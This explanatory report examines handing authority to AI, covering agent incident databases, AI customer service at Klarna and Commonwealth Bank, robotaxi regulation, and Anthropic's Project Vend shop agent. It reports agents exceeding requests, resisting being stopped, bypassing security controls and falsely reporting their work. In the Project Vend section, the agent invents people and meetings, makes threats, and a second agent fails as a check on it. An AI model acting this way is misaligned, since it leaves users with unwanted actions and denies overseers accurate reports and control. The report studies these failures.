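Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents, as of June 2026. They searched these for agents by product name, tag and title, then checked the candidates against news reports, which left 695 incidents. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also separated incidents where a person took part in each step (low autonomy) from those where the agent took the lead (high autonomy).

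| Kind of failure | Example | Of 453 low-autonomy incidents | Of 242 high-autonomy incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent goes beyond the request | An agent asked to find cheap eggs buys them | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| The user cannot restrain the agent | Replit | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| There is no time to intervene | PocketOS | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent fails | OpenClaw | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
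| Nobody can repair the effects | Antigravity | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| A permission extends to other uses | Kiro | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

Agents went beyond the request in the same share of incidents at both levels of autonomy. The largest difference was in whether anyone had time to intervene, which makes sense because a person who takes part in each step can often reject a bad result before it does harm. But Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the sizes of these numbers. Journalists choose which failures to report, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent, so they also involve different products.

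The percentages are shares of failures that became public, so they do not measure how often an agent fails per task. The search also missed some incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, it missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. The count also depends heavily on which cases qualify. Wang and colleagues count some chatbots and voice assistants as agents, while a database kept by METR lists only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intent. Mint reports that METR's database contained 44 incidents by May 2026.

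The Reddit reports collected by Mittal and colleagues include smaller failures that seldom reach the news. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. In a check against human judgement, 95% of the posts the model identified as failures were correctly identified, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found. Ignored instructions made up 13% of the reports, false accounts of what the agent had done 10%, work outside the task 7.5% and exposed information 2.5%.

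The share of reports about agents that ignored instructions or departed from a plan fell from 31% to 21% over those 18 months. Models may have become better at following instructions, though the share would also fall if people complained more about other things, such as agents that run for hours without making progress.

Mittal and colleagues asked users directly, so their survey comes closer to measuring how many have encountered each failure. Of 17 experienced users, five had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen an agent expose information. These groups are so small that the true share for exposed information could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

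The researchers also asked users what they would change after a failure. The most common answer, at 36% of the longer-term changes, was to give the agent better instructions. When an agent had overstepped its authority, people tended to suggest changing its permissions, which is the more reliable remedy for cases like Lemkin's and Yue's. But across all kinds of failure, people who had only imagined the failure suggested this more often than those who had experienced it, who leaned more towards rewriting their instructions and checking the agent's work themselves.

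## Customer service handed to AI and partly handed back

A company may take a year or more to notice that its AI answers customers' questions a little worse than people did, because there is no single moment when something goes wrong, as there was for the users of Replit, OpenClaw and Muse. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, both gave customer service work to AI. Both later reversed some of their staffing changes but left most of that work with the AI.

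### Klarna's first month

In early 2024 Klarna launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, it handled refunds and returns and answered questions in many languages. A month later Klarna announced the results in a press release, which FF News reprinted as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
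| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of chats | Two thirds, or 2.3 million conversations | Whether the answers were good |
| Amount of work | Equal to 700 full-time agents | How many people Klarna still needed |
| Time to resolve an enquiry | Under 2 minutes, down from 11 | Whether hard enquiries took longer or went unsolved |
| Repeat enquiries | Down 25% | Whether the other customers got help or gave up |
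| Customer satisfaction | On par with human agents | Whether the human agents had harder chats |

The fall in repeat enquiries is the best evidence here that problems were being solved, because a customer whose problem remains will often write again. The figure of 700 describes a workload, and TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* notes that it has no connection with the 700 people Klarna laid off in 2022. Customers could still ask for a person, as Direct Selling News reported at the time.

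### How a good average can hide bad service

All of Klarna's measures combine easy and hard enquiries. Suppose the shoe shop gets 1,000 chats a week. In 900 of them, the customer asks something easy, such as where a parcel is. The other 100 are hard, such as one from a customer who has paid twice for shoes that never came.

| | 900 easy chats | 100 hard chats | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
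| Staff solve | 810 (90%) | 80 (80%) | 890 (89%) |
| The assistant solves | 873 (97%) | 30 (30%) | 903 (90.3%) |
| Average time with staff | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Average time with the assistant | 1.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.85 minutes |

These invented times match Klarna's averages of 11 minutes before the assistant and under two minutes after. The assistant also solves slightly more chats overall, but it leaves 70 hard problems unsolved each week, compared with 20 for the staff.

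If *h* is the share of enquiries that are hard, switching to the assistant changes the overall success rate by

7 × (1 − *h*) − 50 × *h* = 7 − 57*h* percentage points.

The average therefore improves as long as fewer than about 12% of enquiries are hard, however much those customers suffer.

Hard problems also tend to matter more. Say that an unsolved easy chat costs the shop $2 in lost business, an unsolved hard one costs $40, and staff earn $20 an hour. If staff answer everything, lost business and wages total about $4,650 a week. If the assistant answers everything, lost business is about $2,850, so the shop saves money despite the worse service (ignoring the price of the assistant). The total is lowest, at about $1,520, if the assistant takes the easy chats and staff take the hard ones. The boundary of trust here lies between easy and hard enquiries, and the manager can't find it from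 the overall average.

To split the work this way, the shop has to recognise a hard chat early. If its software sends half the hard chats to the assistant by mistake, the weekly cost rises to about $2,190.

Splitting the work also makes the staff look worse, because their average chat now takes 20 minutes instead of 11, even though nobody has slowed down. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which AI takes the routine calls and people get harder problems that take longer. Equal satisfaction scores at Klarna are therefore weak evidence that its assistant was as good as a person, because if the assistant had the easier chats, it should have scored higher.

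### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025, after Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave Bloomberg an interview. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

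Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, took him to mean that the AI had lowered quality. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* says that the chatbot handled routine enquiries efficiently but struggled where customers needed judgement or empathy. This is plausible and matches the shoe shop example. But Siemiatkowski also spoke of investing in "the quality of the human support", and he hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents whose work Klarna outsourced. Some of the decline may therefore have come from cheap outsourced support, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

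The rehiring was also much smaller than the headlines suggested. Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки* reports that the pilot had two agents, who worked remotely and logged in when needed, as Uber drivers do. Klarna planned to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app. It still expected its workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that by 20 May Siemiatkowski had clarified that Klarna was not backing away from AI in customer service.

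### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reports that the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. The bank said that automating simple queries would leave its staff more time for complex ones.

In July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of the bot. It told the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, that the bot had reduced the number of calls. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* puts the claimed reduction at 2,000 calls a week.

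In *WIN*, the Finance Sector Union calls the bank's claim "an outright lie" and says calls were increasing so much that managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The bank would not disclose its call volumes, and the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank dropped the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 workers, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

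Both accounts could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 5,000 more than before, the bot would be useful and the staff would still be busier. In that case, the bank would have misjudged demand, and the bot might have worked as intended. The bot may also have frustrated some callers, who rang again and added to the total. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the call records.

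Even if the bot cut calls by 2,000 a week, as the bank claimed, 45 jobs seems like a lot to cut. Microsoft, which built the bank's new customer service platform with it, says the contact centre handled 50,000 phone calls a day, so 2,000 a week is less than 1% of the total. Information Age reports that the centre had 2,400 staff. Each would then take roughly 100 to 150 calls a week, so 2,000 calls would be the work of about 14 to 19 people. The bot may also have shortened the calls that still reached staff, but 1% growth in demand would have cancelled out the claimed reduction.

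### Why the decline is hard to notice

Both companies had plenty of customer service data, but a slow decline in a small group of enquiries is hard to find even for someone looking for it. Suppose one in ten of the shoe shop's customers with a hard problem leaves a rating, which gives the shop ten such ratings a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 290 ratings from before the change and 290 from after, or 29 weeks of ratings on each side. Most companies would have changed the software again by then, and ratings can mislead anyway, as they did with ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

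Growth in the number of customers doesn't rule out losses due to poor service, since customers who leave seldom explain why and new ones may replace them. Klarna (2026) reports that it had 122 million active consumers in the third quarter of 2026, eight million more than a year earlier. The increase would be the same if the company had gained ten million and lost two million who had given up on its customer service, though there is no evidence that this happened.

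At Commonwealth Bank, the staff who had to answer the extra calls noticed the problem. Their union could demand an explanation, and a tribunal could hear the dispute. Other cuts at the bank, which became public in July 2026, affected people with less protection. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026) reports that the bank cut hundreds of chat support workers as AI took over their tasks. Many were contractors at a call centre near Johannesburg. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* notes that Australia's rules on consultation and redundancy generally do not cover contractors. The bank may have judged the workload correctly this time, but if it hadn't, the contractors had little power to make it reconsider.

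A company that discovers the decline late may also have nobody to take the work back. Commonwealth Bank changed its mind within weeks, while the 45 workers, some of whom had been there for decades, were still available. If it had waited a year, it would have had to recruit and train replacements. IBTimes UK, citing CNBC, reports that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI later rehired in a costly reversal. That share depends heavily on what counts as replacing someone, but the expense is plausible. Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, Comyn (2026), warns in *The AI future Australia chooses to build* that companies which cut staff first to force faster change can weaken their capability.

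When the last experienced people leave, the company also loses the ability to compare its assistant with a person on this month's hard cases. The shoe shop could avoid this by sending a random tenth of its chats to staff. The staff and the assistant would then get the same mix of easy and hard chats, and the shop would keep a few people who know the work. Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, kept more of its people. According to IBTimes UK, its chatbot took about 47% of enquiries, and the company retrained many of the affected staff as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs. Moving some of them back to customer service would presumably be quicker than hiring new people.

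### Customer service in 2026

Neither company returned to a mainly human service. In November 2025, six months after Klarna's supposed reversal, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) also quotes him as saying that he did not believe hiring was the right approach at that point. By early 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, Klarna's workforce had fallen from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, and he expected it to drop below 2,000 by 2030. The 850 figure contradicts the popular story that Klarna gave up on AI. But like the 700 in 2024, it measures volume and does not show whether hard enquiries now get better answers.

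Commonwealth Bank's published measure of success covers only messaging. Microsoft reports that in May 2026 about 84.6% of the bank's "self-service messaging interactions" were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. People Matters and Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* both reported this as nearly nine in ten customer conversations. But the bank handles more than two million conversations a month by phone and message. If 50,000 a day are phone calls, they make up about 1.5 million of that total, leaving around half a million messaging conversations. Resolving 84.6% of those would amount to roughly a fifth of all conversations. The voice bot may resolve some calls too, but the percentage does not include them.

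The bank's software now tries to separate easy enquiries from hard ones. It sends simple questions to a chatbot, takes fraud disputes through fixed steps and passes sensitive conversations to a person, along with a record of what the customer has already said. This is close to the cheapest arrangement in the shoe shop, and it depends on the software recognising which customers need a person. The bank hired more than 140 people for its Australian call centres in the first half of 2026. That is consistent with people being more useful for harder enquiries, though the bank may also have had more calls.

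Job cuts are a poor guide to what the AI can do. *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*, in The Business Times, reports that when the bank cut about 120 roles in April 2026, the union said automation had affected six of them. The reversals are also outdated evidence. Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024, and models have improved so much since then that some enquiries it handled badly may now be easy.

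Klarna is already giving AI more to do. In November 2026 it announced a personal assistant that shops, makes bookings and handles returns for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* says the assistant drafts email replies for customers to approve. Klarna is admitting users gradually from a waiting list, whereas its customer service assistant was available in 23 markets within a month of its launch.

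## Robotaxis: widening where and when a car may drive itself

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could decide for themselves which enquiries to give to AI, but a company that runs driverless taxis in California must tell the state where and under what conditions its cars will drive themselves, and it needs permission to expand those conditions. Together they are called the *operational design domain*, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from SAE, an association of engineers, in which the conditions a system is designed for can include the area, weather, time of day and kind of road. Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary of technical standards, gives two examples. One system drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another drives only in daylight within a set area, at up to 25 mph.

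An ODD explicitly limits the authority delegated to a car. Inside it, the car steers, brakes and chooses its route without anyone approving each action. However, cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator, can request information from a remote worker in confusing situations.

The car is also supposed to enforce this limit. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a company to certify that its cars are incapable of driving themselves outside their ODD. Limits on place and time are fairly easy to enforce, because software can check the car's position against a map and the time against a clock. Limits on conditions that the car has to notice are much harder. If an ODD excludes flooded roads and the car mistakes a flood for wet tarmac, it will drive into the water. Guidance from the University of York asks that a car detect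 when its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by stopping somewhere out of the way.

### The steps to a wider domain

California adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. The DMV decides whether a car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers.

| Step | What the company does | What California requires for ordinary cars |
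| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping | People drive the cars around and record lanes, signs and traffic lights | No separate approval |
| Simulation and closed courses | Engineers try the software on difficult situations away from traffic | No separate approval, but the results can support later applications |
| Tests with a safety driver | A person sits at the wheel, ready to take over | A DMV permit and 50,000 miles |
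| Driverless tests | The car drives with nobody at the wheel | A second DMV permit and another 50,000 miles |
| Public use | The company opens the cars to the public | A third DMV permit, with a safety case and records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |
| Paid rides | The company charges fares | CPUC approval of a passenger safety plan, and insurance |
| New areas or roads | The company repeats much of this | A DMV amendment with 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case, and CPUC approval if the passenger plan changes materially |

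Meeting the mileage requirements is weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. In 50,000 miles, a car as safe as those drivers would have an 83% chance of no injury crashes, and a car that had injury crashes three times as often would still have a 57% chance. Companies can drive far more than the minimum, and those with California testing permits drove over nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). But the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case, which it can ask outside experts to review.

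Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes, but little evidence about situations that people handle easily and software does not, because those seldom appear in records of human crashes.

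CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how Waymo's operating domain in California grew. In December 2022 Waymo applied to offer paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, and the commission approved the application in August 2023. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and much larger areas of the state, along with a new vehicle, in November 2025. CPUC staff approved the passenger plan for that last expansion in August 2026, after asking Waymo how it would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during major disruptions.

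San Diego's public transport agency had objected. It feared that stalled robotaxis would block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and it wanted cities to have a say. CPUC staff set the objection aside because the DMV is responsible for road safety and the commission had already refused to give cities a veto. This division of labour is reasonable, but it meant that the agency that would have to deal with a blocked trolley line had no vote at either stage.

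### Cruise and the second movement

In June 2022 the CPUC let General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only at night and in part of the city. Waymo had no such permission in California until August 2023, when the commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

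On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is often the right response. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them. The car was moving to a safe state, of the kind the York guidance recommends, but this caused further injury because the software had misclassified the crash. An attentive human driver would have known that somebody might be under the car.

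The next day, Cruise staff met officials to discuss the crash. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it only the video up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that internet trouble may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also concluded that staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, as well. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000.

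The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how they respond after a crash. It never resumed driverless taxi service. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding it in December 2024.

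The software fault was probably easier to fix than Cruise's credibility, because regulators get most of their evidence from the companies they regulate. If the DMV cannot rely on a company's account of one crash, it has little reason to rely on the company's safety case.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars' crash record with that of human drivers. The Waymo data covers 271.3 million miles driven with no one at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and counts them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

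| Kind of crash | Waymo, approximate number | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The human driver behind may have been at fault in some of the rear-end crashes, but Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

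Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so some of the benefit may come from automatic braking. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested part of this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent human-driven models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). This largely answers the objection about old cars, but the comparison still includes tired and drunk drivers, so it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober person in a new car.

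Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they open fell by the same 82%. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% drop in injury crashes would be about 74%.

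The most useful check comes from outside the company. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. These figures include crashes that damaged only property. For injuries alone, the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

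The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. It counted 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise cars but could not tell whether that was many or few. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Waymo's expansion is also the main reason not to generalize these results too far. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) describes the company gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. By November it operated in 15 cities, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it added that area within about a week. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Denver gets plenty of snow, so the 271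 million miles provide little evidence about driving in those conditions.

### How many miles would show fewer deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate for human drivers as about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. By the rule of three, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower if it drove

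3 / (1.34 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 224 million miles

without a single death. Waymo has passed that distance, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. With one death the fleet would need 354 million miles, and with two 470 million.

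Even a fleet with one fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of covering 224 million miles without a death. A more realistic test allows for some deaths and gives a safer fleet a good chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is half the human one. Over 1.5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 20 deaths and the fleet about 10. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have only about a 4% chance of causing 12 or fewer deaths, so a count that low would be convincing evidence of greater safety. The safer fleet has roughly an 80% chance of achieving it.

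| True death rate compared with human drivers | Miles for about an 80% chance or better of showing it | Further time at Waymo's recent pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% lower | 470 million | 1 year |
| 50% lower | 1.5 billion | 6 years |
| 20% lower | 10.7 billion | 52 years |

The last column assumes 200 million miles a year, since Waymo's total rose by about 100 million in the first half of 2026. A growing fleet would reach the required mileage sooner. The human rate is only a rough standard, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. On Littlewood's cautious view, the count would restart from zero with each new version, and no version would ever reach the required mileage.

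The serious injuries are more informative for now. The cars had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be luck. A car that seldom injures anyone seriously probably seldom kills anyone. That is an inference rather than a measurement, but a strong one for city streets.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In 2025 Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past such buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

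Waymo responded with a recall. In a recall, a carmaker reports a safety defect to NHTSA and offers a remedy, which for Waymo is usually a software update. According to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), Waymo had updated all 2,895 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. But most incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the update, and in November 2026 the agency opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, is also looking into Waymo's behaviour around school buses.

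Such failures barely affect the crash statistics. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to any row of Waymo's table. Even the occasional injury would be hard to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, wrongly passes it 5% of the time, and injures someone in one of every 1,000 wrong passes. The injury crashes from this cause would be

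100 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005 per million miles,

less than 1% of Waymo's overall rate of 0.67. Yet a fleet that drives four million miles a week would pass 20 buses illegally every week and injure somebody about once a year. An 82% reduction in injuries and a persistent danger to schoolchildren can both be true of the same cars.

The fleet also shares its software. A person who misunderstands the rule about school buses is only one driver, and a fine or a scare may teach her. If Waymo's software applies the rule wrongly, several thousand cars will repeat the mistake until an update corrects it. A good update can fix every car overnight, but a poor one leaves them all with the same fault.

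Infobae quotes Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warning that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. He is right that aggregate figures are the wrong place to look for such events. Waymo's defenders can fairly reply that withdrawing the cars would put many riders back with human drivers, who injure far more people per mile. But a regulator could restrict the service without ending it. If the trouble is with school buses, it could keep the cars off certain streets at the start and end of the school day.

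### Freeways, opened and closed twice

California's regulators applied a narrower limit of this kind on freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on the state's freeways in November 2025. In spring 2026, several of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among the signs and lights while police followed, and that he thought he and his fiancée would die. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo let its cars back onto freeways in July.

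In early November three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from all freeways in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesman who called the cars an "imminent hazard" and pointed out that they had entered construction zones again despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo said nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

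California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the department's power to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles may drive. Restricting Waymo's locations let the DMV act within days while leaving the taxis on ordinary streets, where their record is strong. Cruise, by contrast, had lost its entire driverless service. Some Waymo trips now take longer and use streets with more pedestrians, but Waymo has evidence of how its cars perform on those streets.

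A recall requires the company to fix a defect but doesn't necessarily keep its cars out of the situation where they failed. NHTSA opened its second school-bus investigation about a year after the update, and the cars kept encountering school buses in the meantime. Under the freeway ban, by contrast, Waymo has to show that its remedy works before its cars can return to freeways.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In the crash that prompted it, a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the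 remedy the day after the filing, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Ordinary driving provides little of it per mile, because most freeway miles contain neither. If the updated software still entered one closure in 500, it would have an 82% chance of handling 100 test closures without a mistake. Waymo would need about 1,500 tests without a mistake to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Engineers can stage or simulate that many, but Waymo says its cars enter closed lanes only in unusual circumstances. The tests would have to reproduce those circumstances, and the July return to the freeways suggests that earlier tests did not.

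## An office shop run by an AI as a deliberate trial

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Most mistakes in a snack shop cost a few dollars, so the companies could let the model make them and learn where it fails. A robotaxi company cannot learn this way on a freeway, because its cars' mistakes could be dangerous.

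### What the agent could decide

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which covers this first phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to restock and how to answer customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

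Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Without telling the agent, they also acted as the wholesaler that received its orders. In the second phase, the agent could promise customers any price, but it still could not pay for anything itself and had to ask a person before each purchase.

Little money was at risk. AI Central's *AI Runs the Store* reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 at the start to just under $800 a month later.

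### The first month

The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused to order dangerous items. It was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. The $85 profit would have covered about 40% of the month's loss.

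Its largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which employees began ordering after one asked for a cube as a joke. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them below cost. It also gave discount codes to people who asked on Slack, and offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. With that discount, the shop lost money on anything it had marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent agreed with the criticism and announced the end of discount codes, but brought them back within days.

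The agent also invented facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. After an employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver their orders.

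When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes about an imaginary meeting in which security explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke, and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic does not know what started or ended the episode, so it could not write a specific fix.

### What the second phase fixed

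Anthropic used newer models for the second phase, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the other changes.

| Problem in the first phase | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices below cost | The agent could see what each item had cost, and had to research a product before quoting a price | Weeks with a loss largely disappeared |
| Unrealistic delivery dates | The agent had to check delivery times too | Longer but more accurate estimates |
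| Customers who might not pay | The agent could send payment links before ordering | Less risk of unpaid orders |
| Discounts and gifts | A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many gifts, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
| Gullibility | No specific defence | Persisted |

Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. It thinks less of Seymour Cash, which approved about eight of every nine requests to treat customers leniently. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so Seymour Cash was a poor check on the other agent.

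It is hard to know how much each change helped because Anthropic made so many. Customers also gradually tired of asking for discounts, which would have improved the results even with the old software.

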